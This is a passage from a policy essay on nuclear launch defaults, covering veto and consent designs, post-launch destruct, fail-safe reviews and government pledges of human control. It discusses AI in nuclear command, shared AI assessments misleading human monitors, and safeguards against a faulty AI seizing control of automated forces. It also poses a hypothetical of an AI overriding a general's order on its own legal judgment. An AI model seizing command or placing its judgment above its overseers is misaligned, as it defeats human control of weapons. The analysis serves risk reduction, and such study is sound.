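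Transfer on silence replaces automatic release with a second human decision. It could also be added to Winnefeld's design, so that if the president died, the delayed order would lapse unless a successor confirmed it. A false alarm that coincided with a president's fatal heart attack would then not be enough to cause a launch, and the successor could see that no warheads had landed.

The weakness would show in a real attack, when Winnefeld says it would be very difficult to get an executable decision from a successor. That is one of his reasons for letting the dead president's order stand. If three successors are in separate places and each has a 60% chance of being alive and in contact after the attack, at least one of them can act about 94% of the time. If all three are in the capital and live or die together, the figure is still 60%.

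Transferring authority can also lead to conflicting commands, a problem that silence does not cause. A president may regain contact after a successor has taken over, and one may confirm the order while the other cancels it. The rules have to specify whose command counts.

### Three people with a veto

A default-to-launch system becomes safer if several officers can each stop it. Suppose three monitors watch for mistakes, any one of them can veto, and each has a 70% chance of vetoing a false launch. If their judgements are independent, a false launch passes only when all three fail to veto:

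0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

The result worsens quickly if all three monitors trust the same display, because in some false alarms the display may be so convincing that none of them objects. The next table keeps each monitor's overall chance of a veto at 70% and changes only how often such false alarms occur.

| False alarms in which the display fools all three | False launches that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
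| 5% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 30.0% |

In the last row, three monitors are no better than one. A fourth independent monitor would cut the 2.7% to 0.8%, but if the display misleads every monitor in 10% of false alarms, a fourth would cut the 11.0% only to 10.2%.

Human monitors with separate screens may still share a source if one AI model prepares the assessment for all of them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that shared models remove the diversity of thought that lets people notice what the models miss. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns of misidentified targets and unintended escalation even when a human is formally in control. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, observes that the usual model of a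 good human check is Stanislav Petrov, whose reason for doubting the satellites in 1983 did not come from his display.

A monitor who loses the link cannot veto a launch. If one of the three independent monitors loses the link, 9% of false launches go ahead. If two do, 30% go ahead, and if all three do, every false launch goes ahead.

The same vetoes can block a valid response. Suppose each monitor, judging independently, wrongly vetoes 10% of valid responses:

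| Vetoes needed to stop a launch | False launches that pass | Valid responses blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 65.7% | 0.1% |

A government that finds a 27.1% chance of blocking a justified launch intolerable can require two vetoes to stop a launch, but that lets through eight times as many false launches. Under the single-veto rule, an enemy can also prevent retaliation by bribing or impersonating just one monitor.

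If the design required three approvals instead of allowing three vetoes, a monitor's silence would block the response rather than allow it, so one dead monitor would be enough to stop it. The percentages would stay the same if every monitor answered. This design suits a country that fears a mistaken response more than a decapitation strike.

### An easy cancel and a demanding launch

Frank von Hippel had written that the United States had many ways to make sure its missiles launched but "not a single system" for dealing with a mistaken or unauthorised launch. Costlow replied by pointing to the inhibit command, which both the launch centres and the airborne control system can send. He added that Air Force software rules make inhibiting a launch far easier than enabling one.

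The manual behind those rules, the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), applies to software that makes a weapon safe as well as to software that arms or launches it. It is based on four Defense Department standards, which require measures against accidental nuclear explosions, unauthorised use, inadvertent use and poor security. None of the four requires a weapon to work when somebody properly orders its use, though other rules serve that aim.

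Under this arrangement, the missiles hold if nobody sends either command. The imbalance makes sense because a living president can repeat an order that somebody cancelled by mistake, but nobody can undo a launch. It makes less sense once the president is dead, since a mistaken or forged cancellation may then be final. Minuteman's designers addressed this problem by letting further launch votes override an inhibit command.

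An inhibit command cannot stop a missile that has left its silo. Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed extending the veto into the flight in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). Satellites would relay a coded signal to destroy the missile. Range safety officers could already destroy test missiles in flight. If nobody sent the code, the missile would continue to its target.

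Frankel mainly wanted to stop unauthorised launches, but he noted that the system would also give leaders who launched on warning about 20 more minutes to find out whether the attack was real. He acknowledged the objection that a president might "play chicken" with missiles that seemed recallable, but thought the history of the previous 40 years made this unrealistic. The country under the missiles' path could also launch its own before the incoming ones exploded. Frankel therefore rejected relying on a signal that only disarmed the warhead, since the other side had to be able to see that the weapon was gone.

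An enemy who stole the codes could destroy a retaliatory strike in flight. Strategic Air Command refused to put destruct mechanisms on operational missiles because it feared this, according to Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, which quotes the writer Eric Schlosser. An enemy would have almost no chance of guessing a code, since Frankel's 32-bit code has about four billion possible values and the missile would accept only a few attempts. Frankel worried more about espionage. He suggested splitting each code between several centres and adding a second code that permanently switched off the destruct mechanism. Leaders would keep the mechanism working in peacetime and in a crisis, and disable it once they had irrevocably decided on war. If they launched on warning, they would leave it working because they might still need it.

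Frankel also proposed that anyone who inherits the power to launch must inherit the power to destroy. Otherwise, a successor could start a response and be unable to stop it.

### Fail-safe reviews

The American government studied such devices soon afterwards, when a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, reviewed the country's nuclear safeguards in 1992. Much of the committee's report is still secret. *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from the campaign group the Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists five options for post-launch destruct devices, including "active enable" and "active destruct". The names suggest opposite defaults. A warhead with an active-enable device would presumably stay harmless unless it received a signal in flight, while one with an active-destruct device would work unless a signal destroyed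 it. There is little public information about what the committee recommended or whether anyone built the devices. Its work on coded locks had a clearer result, as the navy finished adding them to ballistic missile submarines in 1996 or 1997.

A fail-safe review is an independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and the systems around them, meant to find ways an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could cause a weapon to be used. Congress ordered a new American review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. It ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. NTI now wants every nuclear-armed country to hold such reviews regularly.

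In February 2026 five organisations, including NTI and networks of former officials in Europe and Asia, called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards. The European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026) stresses that each country can act alone, without negotiation, a treaty or verification. This makes a review easier to begin, but rivals cannot check whether a country has removed a dangerous default. NTI has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Its list of participating countries does not include Russia or North Korea, the two countries whose arrangements for a leader's death cause the most concern.

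NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if that person relies on AI-generated assessments or has too little time to keep up without them. Reviewers can no longer assume that systems behave largely as designed or that testing will reveal their faults. A review following this advice would examine the shared display as well as the people who hold the vetoes.

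Supporters put very different measures under the name "fail-safe". Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, includes everything from a no-first-use policy to limits on the president's sole authority, and NTI's *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time* asks reviewers to look for ways to give leaders longer to decide. Only some of these measures affect what happens when a person is silent:

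| Measure | Bearing on the default |
|---|---|
| Coded locks | Strengthen default-to-hold, because a crew that receives no code cannot fire |
| Two-person rule | Adds a hold, because either person's silence stops the action |
| A second official who must approve the president's order | Adds a hold at authorisation |
| Post-launch destruct devices | Add a stage after launch, whose default depends on the device |
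| Longer decision time | Leaves the default alone but makes silence less likely |
| Arm/safe switches | None; they prevent accidental detonation |
| Staff screening | None; it reduces the risk from unreliable people |
| No-first-use policy | None; it limits which orders a leader may give |

### Forethought's safeguards for automated forces

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has applied lessons from nuclear command to armed forces in general. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, starts by observing that officers and soldiers can question, delay or refuse an order. If obedient machines replace them, a hacker, a plotter or a faulty AI system that gains control at the top could direct much of the force without resistance.

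Torges proposes three kinds of safeguard. "Integrity of command" means that forces act only on genuine orders, which requires cryptographic authentication and well-protected equipment. It guards against forged commands and forged vetoes, but a perfectly authenticated system can still default to either launching or holding when no message comes. "Containment" limits how much of the force any one commander or computer can reach, and avoids giving them all the same flaw. If ten separate systems each control a tenth of the missiles, an intruder in one cannot launch the rest. Containment reduces the damage from a bad default but does not change the default. If all ten systems launch when no message comes, an outage that affects them all still launches every missile.

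"Soundness of command" checks the orders themselves, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Requiring a second party's agreement creates a default-to-hold stage. A right to refuse is only a veto, so the order proceeds unless the subordinate refuses. Of the three safeguards, this one has the most bearing on defaults, but governments are the least likely to adopt it. Torges expects leaders to resist it because it limits their control, and to welcome the other two because they protect that control.

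It is also hard to build into a machine. In *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, also from Forethought, Davidson (2026) imagines a general who orders an automated corps to seize the US Capitol and supplies a Justice Department memorandum calling the operation lawful. The AI system coordinating the corps finds the legal reasoning unsound. If it obeys, it may assist a coup, but if it refuses, it places its own reading of the law above that of the responsible human office. Its designers could have it refer the dispute to a court or another commander, but they would still have to decide what the corps does if nobody answers.

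## What governments have promised about human control of nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised or endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association, which collects these statements, lists China, France, Russia, Britain, the United States, India and Pakistan. It lists no such statement from Israel or from North Korea, whose nuclear law provides for an automatic strike.

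All the listed statements came after January 2021, when an American commission on artificial intelligence recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Governments used different wording, and none of the listed wording covers what happens if the human doesn't answer.

It helps to ask whether each promise rules out default-to-launch and whether it rules out transfer on silence. A government that had built a default-to-launch system with a veto could claim to have kept a promise of human control, because a leader chose to switch the system on and an officer could veto a launch. A promise clearly rules out default-to-launch only if its wording contradicts that claim.

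### "Informing and executing"

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing" a government's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

This is one of the broadest promises. "Informing" covers the warning stage, so letting a computer report an attack to the president without any human check would break the promise, even if two officers later turned their keys. "Executing" covers the launch crews. The wording does not mention making the decision, presumably because the three governments assumed a leader would do that.

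If the officer with the veto dies and the missiles launch at the deadline, nobody is involved in the launch when it happens, so on a natural reading the government has broken its promise. The argument that it broke its promise is weaker if the officer is alive, watches the countdown and lets it run out, because a person who could have stopped the launch was arguably involved in it. Transfer on silence avoids this problem because the person who receives the authority, such as a British submarine commander acting on the prime minister's letter, is a human in control.

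Britain also promised, in its defence AI strategy of June 2022, that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever use it made of AI. Taken literally, this rules out a letter that tells the commander to use their own judgement if the prime minister is dead, because a naval officer would then be in control. Britain presumably regards the letter itself as political control exercised in advance. A defender of default-to-launch would make the same argument about a machine that a leader had switched on.

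France referred back to the joint commitment in its national report for the 2026 NPT conference.

### What China declined and what it accepted

Most of the 2022 sentence reappeared in the "Blueprint for Action" from a September 2024 summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the non-binding blueprint. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan adopted it, but China did not. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

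In the blueprint, the countries agreed that human control and involvement were "especially crucial" for nuclear weapons. GZERO Media overstates this as a promise to keep the weapons "solely in human control", but the word "solely" does not appear in the blueprint's sentence on nuclear weapons. Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, had stated the American position more strongly that summer, saying autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". That would rule out a machine that starts a launch countdown, even if a human could veto the launch.

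GZERO Media does not report any explanation from China for the refusal. Experts had told the outlet that Beijing favoured human control of powerful weapons but avoided direct official statements on the subject.

Two months later, on 16 November 2024, President Xi Jinping made such a statement with President Biden, affirming the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This sentence is much narrower than the one in the blueprint because it covers only the decision. It would allow one computer to supply the warning and another to carry out the order. It also does not clearly forbid default-to-launch, since a leader could claim to have made the decision by activating the system.

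China's November 2025 white paper on arms control adds little. It calls for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. But a leader who switches on an automatic system can accept responsibility for whatever it does, and a launch the leader approved in advance is authorised.

### "In the loop" and "positive human actions"

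The Biden administration promised in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Under the Defense Department's 2012 definition, an officer who can only veto an action is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop." If that definition applies, the review rules out default-to-launch at the execution stage. Whether it applies is open to dispute, because the department adopted it for conventional policy on autonomous weapons rather than for nuclear command.

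The Trump administration kept the principle in its national report for the 2026 NPT conference but changed the wording. It promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, which allows no exceptions, even in a crisis. But it dropped the earlier reference to "all actions critical to" those tasks, so a government could argue that one human somewhere in the process is enough. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation, and there is no sign that the administration intended a loophole.

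Congress came closest to default-to-hold language in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which protects the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions. A system that fires when its crew is silent would go against this policy, because waiting for a countdown to end is not a positive action.

The section has two gaps. It covers execution, so it does not clearly rule out a computer that sends a launch order when the president fails to answer, as long as crews must still turn their keys. It also covers only AI, and a default-to-launch system can consist of just a sensor, a clock and a switch. The six-hour timer in the 1961 Minuteman design, for example, needed no AI.

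None of these American texts prevents launch authority from passing to someone else when the president does not respond. They refer to the president's decisions, and a lawful successor who takes over makes decisions as president. They do not specify whether a commander using authority given in advance is carrying out a presidential decision or making a new one.

### Russia, India and Pakistan

In its national report for the 2026 conference, Russia wrote that human involvement and judgement always "play a decisive role" where nuclear weapons are concerned, under strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. The quotation comes from an unofficial machine translation, so little can be inferred from its exact wording.

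On the usual account, Perimeter is compatible with this statement because leaders activate it and officers in a bunker take the last step. A fully automatic version would be harder to reconcile with it, because sensor readings would determine whether the missiles launched, and people would have decided only whether to switch the system on.

Two sources quote India's promise differently. The Arms Control Association quotes Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri as telling the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) quotes him as saying that the decision to use them "would be taken by humans". The second version is a little stronger, because a human can keep a decision under control by supervising a machine, but "taken by humans" suggests that a human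 makes the decision. Neither version specifies when a human must decide, so neither rules out the argument from activation.

Pakistan said it supports the principle of "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. The statement does not define "meaningful."

In the table, "arguably" means that the natural reading forbids the design but a government could plausibly argue otherwise.

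| State | Wording | Legal force | Rules out launch unless vetoed? | Rules out transfer on silence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" in informing and executing decisions | Political commitment | Arguably | No |
| Britain, 2022 | "Human political control" at all times | National policy | Arguably | Arguably, if an officer decides alone |
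| United States, 2022 posture review | Human "in the loop" for all critical actions | National policy | Yes at execution, if the 2012 definition applies | No |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024, including Pakistan | Human control and involvement "especially crucial" | Non-binding | Arguably | No |
| United States and China, 2024 | Human control over the decision | Joint political statement | No | No |
| United States, section 1638 | "Positive human actions" in execution | Statement of policy in a statute | Yes at execution, for AI systems | No |
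| China, 2025 | Human "ultimate responsibility" and control | National policy | No | No |
| United States, 2026 report | Human "in the loop" in all cases | National policy | Yes at execution, if the 2012 definition applies | No |
| Russia, 2026 report | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" | National policy | Arguably | No |
| France, 2026 report | Refers to the 2022 joint commitment | National policy | Arguably | No |
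| India, 2026 | Decisions stay under human control | Official statement | No | No |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" | Official statement | Depends on "meaningful" | No |

None of these texts is a treaty. A government could abandon most of them by publishing a new policy, but repealing section 1638 would take an act of Congress.

### Resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate" AI. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asked those states to inform relevant forums,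 voluntarily and without prejudice to national security, how they were putting the policies into practice.

The demand is broader than section 1638 because it also covers systems without AI, so it would apply to a simple timer. But an officer with a veto provides "oversight", so a default-to-launch system could meet the demand. The paragraph on national policies is harder to reconcile with default-to-launch, because a computer that starts a countdown based on its sensor data seems to initiate a decision. A government could reply that the leader initiated the decision by switching the computer on. The resolution does not forbid transfer to another human.

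General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so even a "demand" creates no legal duty. The vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian research institute, lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, although the resolution takes note of American, Chinese, British and French promises.

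The best-documented official reason concerns a companion resolution on military AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation, which feared that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under centralised control. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. Klare finds its vote on nuclear command consistent with the same outlook. That is plausible, but the outlook does not explain the British and French votes, since neither country was among the five states that opposed the companion resolution in committee.

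ORF thinks the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid future commitments that might constrain their strategy. Ballawar, who has worked with India's foreign ministry, sees no Indian opposition to the goal. He thinks India abstained because the text did not fully reflect the security concerns of all states, especially nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, and because India wants rules that apply equally to everyone. These are analysts' interpretations rather than the governments' own explanations.

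Governments could also have objected to parts of the text unrelated to human control. The text opens by reaffirming that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence could reject that sentence and still want a human to give every launch order. The votes are therefore poor evidence that anyone plans an automatic system. They do show that governments willing to make a promise in their own words may refuse to accept it in a text written by other states.

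### Conferences, appeals and talks in 2026

The NPT review conference, held from 28 April to 22 May 2026, was an opportunity to turn separate national promises into a common one, but it was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), states could not resolve disagreements over Iran's nuclear programme and the US-Israeli war on Iran. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, did not put the final document forward because he saw no consensus.

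The quarrels around the conference made a joint text on human control less likely, although human control did not cause the conference to fail. The United States proposed multilateral talks on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. China's disarmament director said his country had "no interest" in them and saw them as a way to shift responsibility for disarmament to others. The Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the conditions for a substantive dialogue were lacking.

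On 16 July, Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others adopted the Rome Declaration at an assembly on AI and nuclear war with more than 200 participants. They called for meaningful human control, longer decision times, better crisis communications, fail-safe reviews and a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems (European Leadership Network, *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, 2026). The declaration does not bind any government. The proposed treaty would have to define "reckless", because builders of a default-to-launch system would probably not consider their own system reckless.

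The arms control advocate Daryl Kimball urged Presidents Trump and Xi to open talks on nuclear risk and on rules for AI in nuclear systems when they met in Washington in September (Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). The two governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A working channel could help officers in one country ask the other about a suspicious alarm, but it would not change what either country's missiles do if nobody answers.

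In October the UN Institute for Disarmament Research announced a forum on military AI. The forum belongs to a new centre that has received money from all five nuclear powers recognised under the NPT, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The institute's director, Robin Geiss, said that AI was gradually entering early warning and reconnaissance, and that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control".

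UN negotiations on autonomous weapons were also slow. In November they produced a plan to develop regulations by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the outcome, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

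### Agreement on a phrase

Kimball calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definitions, no rules for applying it and no means of holding one another to account. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that one country may understand "human control" as a human in the loop and another as a human on the loop. Two governments could therefore sign the same commitment even if one has a system that launches only when a human approves and the other has a system that launches unless a human stops it.

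They may also disagree about which equipment the sentence covers. Su and colleagues report that in China "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. The American term covers the infrastructure for monitoring events, planning, deciding and directing forces. A promise about these systems would therefore cover more in the United States than in China.

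Russia has used the same problem to argue against new rules. In a comment to the UN on military AI, it called human control an important constraint but opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection has some merit, but states can usually resolve an undefined term by negotiating a definition.

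A more useful promise would specify what the weapons do if no one responds to an alarm. For example, a government could promise that no nuclear weapon will launch unless an authorised person orders it after the alarm. The words "after the alarm" would rule out the argument that switching the system on was enough. The promise would still allow authority to pass to a second person if the first didn't respond, because the second person would have to give the order. It would need another clause to specify whether the crew must also act or the order may go straight to the missiles.

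The European Leadership Network suggests a different minimum, under which decision-makers know which assessments come from AI, can challenge them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. These conditions would help a leader who answers, but a complete rule would also need to specify what happens when a leader doesn't.

### One condition in the software

Even a well-drafted promise would be very hard to check. Arms control inspectors have mostly counted and measured objects, such as missiles, bombers and silos. A consent system and a veto system may contain exactly the same objects and differ in one condition in a program:

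- Consent: launch if a valid yes arrives before the deadline.
- Veto: launch at the deadline if no valid no has arrived.

Default-to-launch and default-to-hold systems can have identical sensors, screens, keys and cables. If inspectors watched 100 drills and the officers answered every time, both systems would behave the same way. The difference would show only in a drill where the officers stayed silent.

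Inspectors could insist on such a drill, but it would show only how the program behaved that day. The host might have loaded a different version for the visit or might install another afterwards. Even without deception, the program could be set to hold in peacetime if no human responds, but to launch in the same situation at the highest alert level. Inspectors who visited in peacetime would then see a default-to-hold system.

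Reading the program would be more reliable than watching it run. Inspectors could examine an approved copy, compute a digital fingerprint of it and later check that the installed program had the same one. But the host would have to show them how the system authenticates orders, how long it waits and which communication links it uses. Few governments would reveal these details, because an enemy could use them to block a launch order or forge a veto. The fingerprint would also cover only the computers that the inspectors could see. If a relay station elsewhere were set to launch the missiles when it received no message, the program on the officers' console might show no sign of it.

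AI would also make verification harder. Inspectors can in principle find a deadline and a condition in ordinary code. If a trained neural network weighed the sensor data, the time elapsed and the lack of an answer, there might be no single line of code to find, and inspectors would have to infer its behaviour from tests that could never cover every situation. ORF reports that non-nuclear states are concerned that rivals become more suspicious of one another because it is hard to verify how far AI has been built into nuclear systems.

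Hardware is easier to inspect. If a warhead is stored several miles from its missile, people must fetch and fit it before any program can launch it, and inspectors can confirm where it is. A key switch that physically breaks the firing circuit also gives some assurance, provided inspectors can trace every other path a launch signal could take to the missile.

Some states appear to be giving up this visible kind of hold. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2026 yearbook, as summarised by the Arms Control Association, India was believed to have no warheads regularly deployed on missiles in January 2025 and 12 a year later. China has been working on launch-on-warning systems and has begun to keep some silo missiles at higher readiness. These changes leave outsiders more dependent on what the two governments say about their procedures and software, though they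 do not make either force default-to-launch.

### What an unverified promise can do

Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check whether they follow best practice. A domestic audit would avoid showing secrets to an enemy, though a rival would have to take its findings on trust. The European Leadership Network proposes starting with voluntary exchanges about national principles for human control, notice of exercises involving autonomous systems, and agreed procedures for AI incidents. It compares these with the Vienna Document, under which European and other states exchange military information and announce large exercises.

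Supporters of political norms do not claim that such norms work like inspections. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore institute RSIS, acknowledges that every nuclear-armed state opposed resolution 80/23 or abstained, but describes it as a useful platform for continuing discussion. The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026.

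Some evidence suggests that promises last. The Trump administration reversed its predecessor's UN vote on military AI but kept a human in the loop in its own nuclear policy. China declined the Seoul wording in September 2024 and accepted a narrower sentence in November. Neither case proves that the promise changed what anyone built. Both governments may have described what they already intended to do, since leaders have their own reasons for not letting a machine start a nuclear war.

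A promise can also help people inside a government challenge a proposed automatic system. An American official can cite section 1638 against it, and a member of Congress can ask whether it requires a positive human action. These challenges don't require foreign inspectors, but they work only in a country where officials and legislators can ask such questions and expect an answer.

Breaking the promise would do the most harm to a government that wanted default-to-launch as a deterrent, because it would have to announce the system for an enemy to fear it, and so break the promise in public. A government that wanted the system only to reassure its own leaders could keep it secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, and keep saying that humans were in control.
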